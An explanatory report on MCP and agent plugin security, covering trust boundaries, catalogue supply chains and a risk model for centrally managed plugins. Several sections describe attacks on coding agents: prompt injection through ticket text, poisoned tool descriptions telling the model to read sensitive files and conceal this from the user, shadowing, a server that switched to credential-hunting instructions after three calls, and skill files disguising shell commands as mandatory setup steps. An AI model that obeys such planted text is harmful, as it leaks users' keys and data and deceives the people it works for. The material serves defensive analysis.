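# Model Context Protocol and Plugin Trust Boundaries: Tool Provenance, Managed Plugins and Blast Radius

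## What are MCP servers and agent plugins, and how does an agent use them?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to find and call external tools and data. A language model only produces text. To work as an agent, which reads files, queries databases or opens tickets and then decides what to do next, it needs another program to turn its text into those actions. An MCP server is one such program. A plugin is an installable bundle that can contain MCP servers, written instructions and scripts. Often the person running the agent wrote none of these components and does not control when they change.

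Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024. Before that, a developer who wanted to connect an AI application to a tool often had to write a connector for that one pair, so ten applications and twenty tools could require two hundred connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs one implementation, or thirty in all. Among Anthropic's competitors, OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced in April that it would too. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had set up under the Linux Foundation. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the aim was vendor-neutral governance. The project has a public registry, an index in which publishers list their servers.

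The current revision of the specification dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits when it released the revision. Automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, so the figure is a poor estimate of how many people use MCP, but it leaves little doubt that the protocol is widely used.

### The parts and how they connect

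Suppose a company has 2,000 developers who each use a coding agent on their own laptop. Its administrators distribute a plugin that connects the agent to the issue tracker where the company keeps bugs and feature requests. The plugin contains a skill that describes how the company writes issues, a hook that runs a short script whenever a session starts, and an MCP server that can search, read, create and comment on issues.

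Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a chapter of the specification, divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application the developer runs, here the coding agent. It holds the conversation with the model, controls which servers may connect and enforces any consent rules. For each server, the host creates one client, a component that communicates only with that server. A developer whose agent also uses a database server and a documentation server therefore has one host, three clients and three servers.

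The maintainers wanted each server to receive only the information it needs. The full conversation should stay with the host, and no server should be able to see into another. The tracker server receives the search term "login timeout" but doesn't need the reason for the search. This separation limits what servers can read, but everything they send back can still reach the same model.

MCP servers can offer tools, resources and prompts, which Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) distinguishes by who controls them. The model decides when to call a tool, which is a function that fetches or changes something. The host application decides when to attach a resource, which is a piece of data such as a file or a project's change history. The user picks a prompt, which is a ready-made template, typically from a menu or with a slash command. Tools raise the hardest security questions of the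 three because a language model decides whether to act.

The specification defines two standard channels between client and server. With stdio, the client launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges lines of text with it over the process's standard input and output (Model Context Protocol, *stdio*, 2026). Operating systems usually give a program all the rights of the user who starts it, so the server ordinarily has them too. Easy Sec Blog's *Securing MCP*, a minor source, lists what those rights cover: the file system, environment variables, SSH keys, tokens and browser sessions. Red Hat's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* advises running local servers in a sandbox, which restricts what they can execute and reach.

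The other standard channel is Streamable HTTP, which sends each client message as a web request. According to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, this type of server is an independent process that can handle many clients. When it runs on someone else's machine, it cannot open files on the laptop and works with what the agent sends it. The example company can choose between up to 2,000 local copies of the tracker server, each with one developer's rights, and a single remote service that handles everybody's requests.

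### One call from start to finish

Suppose the tracker server runs locally, and a developer asks the agent to find the open ticket about the login timeout and add a comment that links to a fix.

The host creates a client, and the client launches the server. The client may then send an optional discovery request to learn which protocol versions and features the server supports. Before the July 2026 revision, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, every connection began with a mandatory handshake that established a session. Now each request carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities. Because older servers may still need the handshake, a client that supports both generations should try the discovery request first and fall back to the handshake if it gets no response it recognises. In *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, Anthropic promised support across its own products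 "soon".

Next the client asks for the list of tools, and the server returns its tool definitions. One of them might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "add_comment",
  "description": "Add a comment to an issue in the tracker",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "issue_id": { "type": "string" },
      "text": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["issue_id", "text"]
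  }
}
```

Whoever controls the server controls every word of that definition, and the list of tools can change. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to offer different tools at different times or to callers with different permissions. The server can notify clients that have subscribed to such changes. It also indicates how long a client may keep a copy of the list, which is five minutes in the specification's example.

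The host then puts the definitions into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it produces any output. The specification treats a tool's name as unique only within its own server, so names can clash if, for example, two servers both offer a tool named `search`. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deals with this by adding the plugin and server names to the tool's name, using the pattern `mcp__plugin_<plugin-name>_<server-name>__<tool>` given in Anthropic's *Plugins reference*.

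With the request and the tool definitions in its context, the model picks the search tool, fills in the arguments and outputs both as structured text. It infers from the definition that this tool fits a question about tickets, since no programmer wrote a rule linking the two. This is why the definition's wording matters so much and why a hostile definition can do harm.

At this point the host may ask the developer to approve the call. The specification says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop", but in internet standards SHOULD, unlike MUST, marks a recommendation that implementers may set aside for good reason. A host that lets the agent run unattended can therefore still conform. The specification also recommends that the host show the arguments before making the call, so that the user has a chance to notice if it would send data off the machine.

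Once the call is approved, the client sends it to the server, which queries the tracker over the network and returns the matching tickets. The protocol shows the host the request and the result, but not what else the server did in between. A local server could have done anything the developer's account permits.

The client passes the tickets to the model, which reads them as further text in its context, identifies the right one and requests another tool call, this time to `add_comment`. If the server needs more input before it can finish, such as a missing parameter or a confirmation, it returns a request for that input, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

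By now the developer's request, the tool definitions and the contents of several tickets are all in one stream of text. The developer meant some of it as instructions and the rest as data, but the model cannot reliably tell them apart. Webb's *MCP Security Best Practices* attributes the problem to the channel that brings tool descriptions and tool output to the model, because it can also carry instructions. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in the data, which is called prompt injection. Anyone who can file a ticket at the example company could end it with a line that tells the agent to read the developer's access keys and paste them into a comment, and the agent may obey. The tracker server in this case is not malicious and works as its programmers intended, so inspecting its code would reveal nothing wrong.

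### What a plugin adds

An MCP server gives an agent abilities but little knowledge of how to use them. The tracker server can create a ticket, but the agent also has to learn that this company wants every bug report to include steps to reproduce the fault. A skill can supply that knowledge, and a plugin can bundle the skill with the server and other components.

| Component | What it is | What sets it in motion | Portable under Agent Plugins 1.0 |
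|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Written instructions, sometimes with scripts | The agent loads it for a kind of task | Yes |
| Command | A stored instruction with a name | The user calls it | No |
| Hook | A shell command or script | The host runs it at a set event | No |
| MCP server configuration | The start command or web address of a server | The host launches the server or connects to it | Yes |

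The last column refers to a standard that a group of companies published on 6 August 2026. Until then, publishers had to maintain a separate package for each agent they wanted to reach. Vercel says in *Introducing Agent Plugins* that it made the original proposal and refined it with Amazon Web Services, Anysphere (the maker of the Cursor editor), GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google joined as a core maintainer on the day of publication, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). The project has its own governance and is not part of the foundation that oversees MCP.

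Under version 1.0.0 of the Agent Plugins specification, a plugin is a directory with a manifest file, `plugin.json`, at its top level. Skills go in a `skills` folder, and server configurations go in an `mcp.json` file. The manifest needs only an identifier for the version of the standard and a name for the plugin. The plugin's author, version number and source repository are optional.

Version 1.0 does not cover commands and hooks because hosts still handle them too differently. A publisher can include them in a host-specific directory that other hosts ignore. The example company's plugin is therefore only partly portable. A developer who switches to another compatible host may keep the skill and the server but lose the hook, along with any check the administrators relied on it to run at the start of each session.

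Not every host reads the new format. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) lists VS Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Kiro as compatible at launch. Claude Code is not on that list and has its own plugin format, which Anthropic documents with entries for commands and hooks. Apache Magpie, which distributes agent skills, ships both the standard manifest and host-specific ones because no single manifest worked on every host in August 2026.

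The Agent Plugins 1.0 standard leaves out much that matters for security. Kirschner, a core maintainer of the project, lists installation, permissions, approval, sandboxing, publisher identity and signatures among the matters it leaves to others. A compatible host looks in the fixed locations and loads the valid components that it supports. The specification forbids a host from loading package files that lie outside the plugin's directory, but it states that these rules "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess". A host can ask for approval of each component separately, but the format does not require this. If a host asks only about the plugin as a whole, a single yes admits the skill, the hook and the server.

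The approval prompt for tool calls can't be relied on to make up for this. The hook runs when the session starts, before the model has chosen anything, and a local server is already running with the developer's rights before the agent calls its first tool. The MCP project proposal *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server* describes the same weakness in one-click server installation, where a client can execute embedded commands that the user never reviewed.

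The skill avoids the prompt in a different way, because loading instructions into the context need not involve an MCP tool call. Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Yang and colleagues had six language models disguise 471 shell commands from a public library of attack techniques as routine set-up steps. This produced 2,826 skill files. The attacks succeeded 95.5 to 96.1 per cent of the time against the coding agent Gemini CLI and 71.6 to 74.0 per cent of the time against Qwen Code. The agents explicitly recognised a safety problem in about 2 per cent of all runs. Two agents are a small sample, and a host that sandboxes shell commands could still block much of the damage. But agents are supposed to follow the text of a skill, so they have little reason to refuse a set-up step that looks ordinary.

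At the example company, the administrators make the installation decision once for all 2,000 developers.

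## Who trusts whom when an agent calls a tool?

When the administrators install the tracker plugin centrally, they commit 2,000 developers to trusting the maker of the coding agent, the author of the tracker server, the company that runs the tracker and the catalogue that supplied the plugin. These parties are separated by trust boundaries, the points where data, code or authority passes between people or programs that do not fully trust each other. Adding a comment to one ticket depends on five of these boundaries.

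| Boundary | What crosses | Who checks it | What the receiving side assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and host | Authority, as requests and approvals | The user, at the approval prompt | The user understood the request |
| Tool definition and model | Data that can work as instructions | Often only the model | The definition is an honest description |
| Host and server | Code, if the server is local; data in both directions | The host | The user wants this program to run, and its replies are safe to process |
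| Server and the service behind it | Authority, as a credential; data in return | The service | A valid credential means a legitimate request |
| Publisher and catalogue | Code and later updates | The catalogue's reviewers | The version users install is the one the reviewers examined |

The host treats every approval as informed, though many are not. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, found that the approval dialogs of Claude Desktop and of Cline, a coding extension for VS Code, listed every argument but made the user scroll sideways to read long ones. A user can easily miss a password at the far end of a line, especially after approving dozens of calls that day.

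A tool definition should document the tool, but the model may treat it as instructions. The specification does not require clients to check definitions before the model reads them. Huang and colleagues found no automated check in five of the seven clients they examined and only a partial one in the other two. That leaves the model as the main safeguard against definitions that may have been written to manipulate it.

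The host runs a server's code only if the server is local, in which case it launches whatever command the configuration names. A remote server should be able to send only data, though the host still has to process that data safely.

When the tracker server adds the comment, it sends a credential to the tracker, the service behind it. The tracker checks that the credential is valid and permits the action. It receives no part of the conversation, so it cannot distinguish a comment the developer asked for from one produced by a hidden instruction. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The tracker may also record who filed each ticket it returns, but that doesn't show that the text is safe for a model to read.

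Reviewers at a catalogue examine one version of a plugin, and the host then has to install exactly that version. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), researchers at AIR found four coding agents that fetched plugins pinned to an exact commit without checking that they had received that commit. Anthropic and OpenAI have since patched their agents. AIR argued that no catalogue can guarantee this check, because it runs in the agent.

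### How an unused tool can do harm

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's definition. For their tests, Huang and colleagues built a tool that adds two numbers and takes a third argument, a side note. In its description, they told the model to first read two sensitive files, pass their contents as the side note and not tell the user. A model that complied would still return the correct sum, and the server would receive the files through a call the user had approved. The function does little more than add numbers, so a reviewer who read only the code could easily approve it.

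A poisoned tool can cause harm without being called. The host can put tool definitions from every connected server into one context, and the model reads them before it chooses a tool. Suppose a developer at the example company also connects a text-formatting server, and one of its definitions contains an instruction to include the contents of a certain settings file in ticket comments. When the developer asks for a comment, the model may call the tracker server's genuine `add_comment` tool with the file's contents in the text, exposing them to anyone who can read the ticket. None of the formatting server's tools has run, and the tracker's log contains one valid call from an authorised employee.

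This is called shadowing, where one server's definition changes how the model uses another server's tool. The protocol still keeps the servers separate, since the formatting server never receives the tracker's traffic, but the formatting server's description influences the model. Claude Code adds the server's name to each tool's name, which prevents mix-ups between tools with the same name but doesn't stop a sentence in a description from influencing the model. Disconnecting the unused server removes that sentence.

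The terminology is not settled. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula et al., 2026) uses "tool shadowing" for a malicious tool whose name and description imitate a trusted one, but it also describes MindGuard, a defence that looks for poisoned definitions whose tools never run. Such a definition may cause an unrelated call to a powerful tool, or it may change only the arguments of a call. Altered arguments are harder for a user to notice because the approval prompt names the tool the user expected.

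Attackers already use servers in this way. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) documents an active campaign to spread a malicious server through public GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Researchers at Pillar Security discovered the campaign. The server offered text formatting and summarisation and looked harmless at first. After three tool calls, it began returning different instructions, which directed the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history. A developer who read the definitions when connecting would have had little reason to object. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found poisoning in 5.5 per cent of 1,899 open-source servers.

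### How often the attacks work

In November 2025 Huang and colleagues connected seven clients to a malicious server and tried four poisoned tools on each. One was the adding tool. The other three were designed to log the user's tool calls and requests, to present a link with a hidden destination, and to make the agent download and run a script. Of the 28 client-attack pairs, the researchers graded 16 safe, 7 partial and 5 unsafe. Four of the unsafe results were in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the fifth was in Cline. The logging attack comes closest to shadowing. The logging tool was described as taking priority over the tools of all other servers, and in Cursor the model followed that description, so it recorded what the user did with those other tools.

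These results are weak evidence for ranking the clients. The researchers attribute several of the safe results to refusals by the model, so a client could do worse with a different model. They describe the model as constant across clients except for Gemini CLI, but their list of test settings shows Cursor running several models by default and Langflow running a different Claude model from the rest. Cursor's poor results may therefore be partly due to the models it used. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script when "explicitly instructed", so it is unclear how much the poisoned definition contributed. The researchers also name Cline as one of the two most secure clients, although running a stranger's script is arguably the worst of the four outcomes. They give one verdict per pairing, with no success rate over repeated runs, and the software has changed since.

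The lack of automated checks in most clients is the more reliable finding, because it doesn't depend on how a model behaved on a given day. Model refusals are an unreliable substitute for those checks. Huang and colleagues cite MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark that tested 20 agents against 1,312 poisoned cases built on 45 live servers. The attacks succeeded up to 72.8 per cent of the time, and every agent refused fewer than 3 per cent of them. Newer models may refuse more often, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in several of the client tests, but the two studies are too different to measure any improvement.

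Skills can carry hostile instructions too. In the skill-file experiment mentioned earlier, from *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) labelled each disguised command a mandatory "preflight" step and put it in a repository alongside legitimate skills. They then asked each agent, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, to build a simple web app. Both agents could act without approval and had 120 seconds.

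The high success rates reported for both agents mainly measure declared intent. An agent that announced it would run the preflight command counted as exploited, whether or not the command ran. A separate check confirmed execution in only one of 5,629 completed runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and a restrictive sandbox, which they say typically stopped the agent after the announcement. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The experiment shows that the agents readily agreed to run hostile commands, but not how many of those commands would have finished.

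The figure for Qwen Code is also less certain than the one for Gemini CLI. Three small language models classified the transcripts by majority vote, but on Qwen Code they agreed no better than chance. One classified 94.8 per cent of runs as exploited, another 22.4 per cent. Qwen Code often mentioned the preflight step and then moved on without clearly committing to it. One of the researchers labelled a sample of 240 transcripts without seeing the votes, and those labels gave estimated exploitation rates of 95.5 per cent for Gemini CLI and 70.9 per cent for Qwen Code. Both are close to the published rates, although the Qwen Code result depends on how strictly one reads an ambiguous sentence.

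Yang and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound because they tried only one simple disguise. But other features of the design tended to inflate the rates, since the task told the agents to review the available skills and carry out necessary steps without interaction, and no human could intervene. A developer who approves commands one by one might have caught some of them. According to Help Net Security, Google has since deprecated Gemini CLI, so the higher rate applies to a product in decline.

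Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the agent overlooked the step or never committed to it, and only rarely because it recognised a danger. Qwen Code also rejected 74 attacks because the step seemed irrelevant to building a web app, which Gemini CLI never did. Attacks using commands that would send data off the machine succeeded 95.5 per cent of the time against Gemini CLI and 38.5 per cent against Qwen Code, so the choice of agent matters even when neither is safe.

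*SkillHarm* (2026), a benchmark that covers Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, uses a stricter measure. It counts an attack as successful only if the intended harm, such as a file in a particular place, exists afterwards. It also tests skills that change during one task and cause harm in the next.

### The dispute over responsibility

In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued that the protocol itself had a design flaw. A host starts a local server by running the command in its configuration, so anyone who can write to that configuration can run a command of their choice. One example in OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* is Langflow, a web application for building agents, where an outsider could get an access token from a public login address and use it to add a server with a malicious start command.

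The behaviour is present in the official software kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust, which OX linked to more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 server instances. These figures measure how widely people use the kits, but an installation is open to attack only if an unauthorised person can edit its configuration. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

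Anthropic has a good case when developers edit the configuration on their own laptops. The stdio channel exists to start programs, and these developers could type the same command into a terminal, so the configuration gives them no new power. Filtering the commands would also be difficult, because ordinary launchers such as `npx` and `uv` can run whatever package the configuration names. An allowlist that included them would still permit almost anything.

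The argument fails for an application like Langflow, where a stranger on the internet may supply the command. Langflow's developers could fix this without any change to MCP, which supports Anthropic's view that the protocol is not at fault. But OX is right that a risky default in a shared kit repeats the same mistake across many products. If the kit started a new command only after the application confirmed it, the command could still be unsafe, but each developer would have to decide who may confirm it.

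Anthropic also relies on the user's permission. *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability*, by Immersive Labs, quotes Anthropic's reply to a related report about Claude Code, which places "the security boundary at the trust decision". Once a user trusts a folder, the decision also covers configuration that arrives later, including from other branches of the project. Anthropic compares this to how VS Code handles trusted folders. The comparison is fair, but the policy means a user can give permission for a command before it has been written.

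A well-timed prompt doesn't help if it leaves out the dangerous part. Oasis Security's *Envade* describes a flaw in VS Code's dialog for installing MCP servers. In the researchers' demonstration, the dialog showed five fields and saved five more that the user could not see, which was enough to run an attacker's code when the server next started. VS Code 1.119.1 fixes the flaw. The permission argument is weaker still at the example company, because the administrators decide and most developers may never see a dialog.

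The question of responsibility came up again in October 2026, this time over how OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, handled sign-in to remote servers. These servers often require users to sign in through OAuth, a standard in which the server directs the client to a login page, which the client opens in a browser. On Windows, and on the Linux environment that runs inside it, OpenCode passed the page's address to a command shell without properly marking it as data, so the shell could interpret part of the address as a command.

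A malicious server could run code on the developer's machine this way. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In on Windows* (2026) reports that the developer had to start the sign-in, but the attack needed no further consent. Pillar Security's researchers say in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) that they reported the flaw at the end of August. A month later OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, replied that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model". It nevertheless released a fix on 28 September, without a security advisory or an entry in the public CVE list of known vulnerabilities. Automated scanners rely on such entries, so they would not have warned companies still running the old version.

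Anomaly has a point that no client can make a malicious server trustworthy. Someone who connects to one exposes their agent to poisoned definitions whatever the client does. But a poisoned definition works only if the model follows it, and it may also have to get past an approval prompt. The OpenCode flaw gave a remote server the kind of access that people choose remote servers to avoid, without depending on the model's behavior or an approval.

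Other maintainers and researchers have treated very similar faults as vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58062* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another MCP client that let a malicious sign-in address run commands on Windows, and rates the flaw high severity. JFrog, a software security company, reported a flaw in `mcp-remote`, which connects local clients to remote servers, and classed it as critical. That attack also began with a connection to an untrusted server. These cases make Anomaly's position hard to defend, and its own patch suggests that the fault was worth fixing. A project may limit what it promises to protect, but users can act on that limit only if the project publishes both the limit and its fixes for faults outside it.

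### Which party can place which defence

Much of this disagreement is about who could have stopped an attack. Rostamzadeh and colleagues try to answer that systematically with MCP-DPT, a taxonomy that sorts 49 attacks by the part of the system that should stop them. Each attack has a primary defence, at the earliest point where someone has both the information and the authority to prevent it, and a secondary defence that limits the damage if the primary one fails.

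| Layer | Who is in a position to act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's developer | Train the model to refuse harmful instructions and choose tools more safely |
| Host | The application's maker, and administrators through its settings | Limit permissions and check an action before it happens |
| Client | The maker of the client software or kit | Validate what servers return and never run it as code |
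| Server | The server's author and operator | Check inputs, authenticate callers and isolate tools from the rest of the system |
| Transport | Whoever sets up the connection | Encrypt traffic and verify both ends |
| Registry and supply chain | The catalogue's operator and the publisher | Establish where a tool came from and control its updates |

MCP-DPT classifies flaws like the one in `mcp-remote` as client failures, because the client trusts data from a server and uses it to perform an unsafe local action. The OpenCode flaw fits that description. The model never takes part in the attack. Only the client's maker, not a catalogue or a user, can fix the code that opens the sign-in page, whatever the maker's threat model covers.

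Responsibility for local configuration is harder to assign because three parties share control. A web application's developer controls who may edit the configuration, the host's maker controls what an install dialog displays, and the SDK's maintainers control the defaults for both. OX's and Anthropic's arguments each focus on one of these parties. The application and the host would need their own checks whether or not Anthropic patched the protocol, which it has refused to do.

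Rostamzadeh and colleagues make the registry the first line of defence against tool poisoning. That makes sense for a definition that is hostile from the start, since the registry can reject it before it reaches anyone. It works less well for a server that changes its instructions after three calls, as in the campaign Fogel described. Rostamzadeh's taxonomy makes the host the second line of defence against such delayed attacks, because a registry receives only what the publisher submits. Huang and colleagues put more emphasis on the client, where the definition enters the model's context and a check could catch a late change. A careful organisation would check definitions at both the registry and the client.

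The researchers also compared 13 existing defences with their list. Eleven address tool poisoning, but none addresses control-flow hijacking, in which planted text diverts the agent from its intended sequence of calls, for example to skip a validation step. Here, "address" means that a product is in the right position to act against an attack, not that anyone has tested whether it does. The percentages are also rough. In the text, all products but one score zero at the transport layer, while the summary table lists two others at 25 per cent. Still, the overall pattern is believable, because tool definitions are text files that a scanner can read in advance, whereas a hijacked sequence of calls appears only while the agent is running.

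The example company can choose its catalogue, tighten the host's permissions and, if it operates the tracker server, restrict what that server accepts. It cannot retrain the model or repair the client itself. If its developers had used OpenCode on Windows, the fix would have been available from 28 September, but the administrators might not have learned that it was urgent until Pillar published its report on 19 October.

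## How do central plugin catalogues concentrate trust?

Central distribution saves a lot of work, and it may well be safer than letting developers choose their own plugins. But anyone who controls the tracker plugin's catalogue entry, or something the plugin depends on, has a way into every developer's laptop at once.

### The chain behind one plugin

Suppose an outside developer wrote the plugin and keeps it in a public repository. Its `mcp.json` file starts the tracker server with `npx`, which downloads the server and any other packages it needs from npm, the public index of JavaScript packages. A marketplace lists the plugin and points to one version in the repository. The company's administrators select it there and require it for everyone. The coding agent on each laptop then fetches new versions automatically.

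| Link | Who controls it | Whom a hostile change can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | The plugin's author | Every user of the plugin |
| Package index | The maintainers of the server's package and of the packages it needs | Users of every plugin that installs an affected package |
| Marketplace | Its operator and anyone who may approve entries | Users of every plugin in the catalogue |
| Managed settings | The company's administrators | The company's 2,000 developers |
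| Automatic update | The maker of the coding agent | Everyone who runs that agent |

The administrators can reach the fewest people of anyone in this table. The author, the package maintainers and the marketplace operator can all reach the same 2,000 developers, and usually the staff of other companies too. An attacker who steals the author's password doesn't need to know that the company exists. They publish a new version, the marketplace points to it, and the agents install it. Help Net Security quotes AIR's researchers as saying that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so nobody at the company has to do anything. Administrators can restrict which catalogues an agent accepts, but a permitted catalogue can still deliver a bad update. Turning updates off also blocks security fixes, which arrive the same way.

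Some changes bypass the chain. If the tracker server is remote, its operator can replace the program on their own machine without changing the repository, the marketplace entry or the company's settings. OX Security's research lead warns in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) that a remote server may run code entirely different from what its public repository shows. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports a later OX study in which 67 per cent of MCP servers ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled.

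A plugin can also interfere with unrelated software. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* describes a demonstration in Claude Code with a plugin from an unofficial marketplace. The plugin contained a skill for managing dependencies, the outside packages that a program needs. When a developer asked the agent to install a common Python library, the skill directed the agent to a source that the attacker controlled. The altered library worked normally, so the developer had no reason to be suspicious. The skill also stayed active in later sessions. SentinelOne sells security software and reports no victims, but the same kind of attack could put an altered library into the software that the example company ships to its customers.

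### How hard it is to get into a catalogue

Many public catalogues apparently list plugins that nobody has examined, although developers who find them there may assume that somebody has. OX Security submitted a test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and 9 accepted it. Its report, *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, calls the server malicious and says that the nine marketplaces did not review it. The Russian security magazine Xakep reports that the submission contained no real malware and that some of the nine had hundreds of thousands of visitors a month. A malware scanner would therefore have had little to find. The test is good evidence that strangers can publish freely, but weak evidence of how well any marketplace would detect a real attack.

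The formal requirements for publishing can also be minimal. According to the security company Snyk, a person needed only one text file and a week-old GitHub account to publish on ClawHub, a catalogue of skills for the OpenClaw agent.

OX later surveyed 15,465 publicly listed servers, which shared 5,095 hostnames, and concluded that the marketplaces had no review. About 2.3 per cent of the hostnames (117) no longer worked, and only six of those were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Whoever buys such a domain takes over an established catalogue entry without submitting anything, and receives the requests of any agent that still has the old server configured. The danger depends on how many agents still call those addresses.

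OX also found that 15.6 per cent of the hostnames resolve to infrastructure outside the United States. This matters to a company with rules about where its data may go, but it is little help in judging whether a server is hostile. The survey's scope is also unclear, because OX's article mentions five registries, while Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* names only three: the official MCP registry, Cline's marketplace and GitHub's registry.

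AIR went further than OX by trying to get people to install a skill. The company sells its own vetted plugin marketplace, so it benefits when others look unsafe. Its researchers Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo published the results on 22 June 2026, according to Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*. They wrote a skill that promised to build a landing page for the user's brand, and submitted it to a public repository that serves as a marketplace. The repository held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The maintainers accepted the skill after a few days, and it then appeared to have 36,000 stars of its own. AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

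The skill referred agents to a web page that AIR controlled. Once enough people had installed it, AIR changed the page so that agents would download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which counted more than 26,000 agents this way, some of them on corporate accounts. The Hacker News (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed these figures. The total also combines people who came through the catalogue with those who came through the advertisement, so it doesn't measure how much the borrowed stars contributed.

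The skill's acceptance is easier to verify. Hoppe found the file still in the public repository on 23 September, three months after AIR had publicly explained its purpose. Help Net Security reports that the plugin had been pulled, so it may have been removed from some places but not others.

Criminals have used catalogues in much the same way. In August 2026, Zenity Labs, another security vendor, discovered a campaign on skills.sh, Vercel's public registry of skills. The attackers copied legitimate skills and later added code that stole credentials. By 1 August these skills had recorded more than 1.7 million installs, but Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* warns that the registry counts installs, not people. Many of the skills also referred to one another, so one person could be counted several times. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills, but according to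 TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, users still had to delete their installed copies by hand.

### Many small risks or one large one

A calculation with invented numbers shows what changes when a company distributes one plugin centrally. In the first arrangement, each of the 2,000 developers chooses a different plugin, and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance per year of compromising each one. In the second, the administrators vet one plugin for everybody, which reduces the chance to 0.2 per cent. The calculation assumes for now that the compromise of one plugin doesn't change the chance that another is compromised.

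| | 2,000 different plugins | One vetted plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk per plugin | 1% | 0.2% |
| Expected number of affected developers | 20 | 4 |
| Chance that the attackers reach nobody | About 1 in 540 million | 499 in 500 |
| Chance that they reach all 2,000 | 0.01²⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 500 |

With 2,000 different plugins, attacks affect about 20 of the company's developers in a typical year, and almost always between 10 and 30. An attack that reaches every developer at once is practically impossible. With one vetted plugin, the average falls to 4 a year, but the attacker reaches every developer in one year out of 500 and nobody in the rest.

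Central distribution is better on average in this example, unless a company-wide attack does much more damage than 2,000 separate compromises. The separate plugins lead to an average of 20 compromised laptops a year, while the central plugin has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a company-wide attack. The expected damage is equal if a company-wide attack is as harmful as 10,000 separate compromises, five times the number of laptops. That could happen if nobody can work while the company rebuilds every machine. It is less likely if the attacker mainly wants to copy the source code, since one laptop may be enough for that. The separate plugins are much riskier than the central one against such an attacker, because at least one of the 2,000 will almost certainly fail every year.

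A real company distributes more than one plugin. If it distributes 40, each with a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of causing a company-wide compromise, the chance of at least one such compromise is 1 − 0.998⁴⁰, or about 7.7 per cent, in a year and 55 per cent over ten years. Administrators can therefore vet every plugin well and still be more likely than not to face a company-wide compromise within a decade.

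Letting developers choose their own plugins also works poorly at this scale. Suppose each developer picked 40 plugins, all different from everyone else's, and each plugin had a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year. An attacker would then reach about a third of the developers every year, or 662 people, compared with an average of 154 under central distribution.

### What independence leaves out

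Those 662 people would need 80,000 different plugins between them, which is unrealistic. Developers tend to install the same popular plugins, and different plugins can rely on the same packages and run on the same few coding agents. A company that lets its staff choose their own plugins can therefore also suffer a company-wide compromise, and it might take longer to notice that the incidents have one cause.

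The 40 managed plugins are not independent either. If they all come from one marketplace, a stolen operator's account could expose all of them together. The effect on the 7.7 per cent depends on whether the marketplace adds risk of its own. If each plugin's risk stays at 0.2 per cent but all 40 always fail together, the chance of a company-wide event drops to 0.2 per cent, although the event would be far harder to clean up. If the marketplace adds a risk of, say, 1 per cent a year, the chance rises to 8.6 per cent, including the chance of losing all 40 at once. An administrator who knows only the risk of each plugin can't tell which case applies.

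AIR's work on hijacked skills shows how badly the assumption can fail. Help Net Security reports AIR's claim that 925 skills in active use had been hijacked from their original maintainers and reached 134,000 agents. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* says the skills were loading instructions and packages from dead links, and that AIR itself registered those links and took control. Sequoia has invested in AIR and has reason to make the result sound impressive. Still, its version is more specific, and if it is right, the 134,000 are agents AIR could reach, not victims of a criminal.

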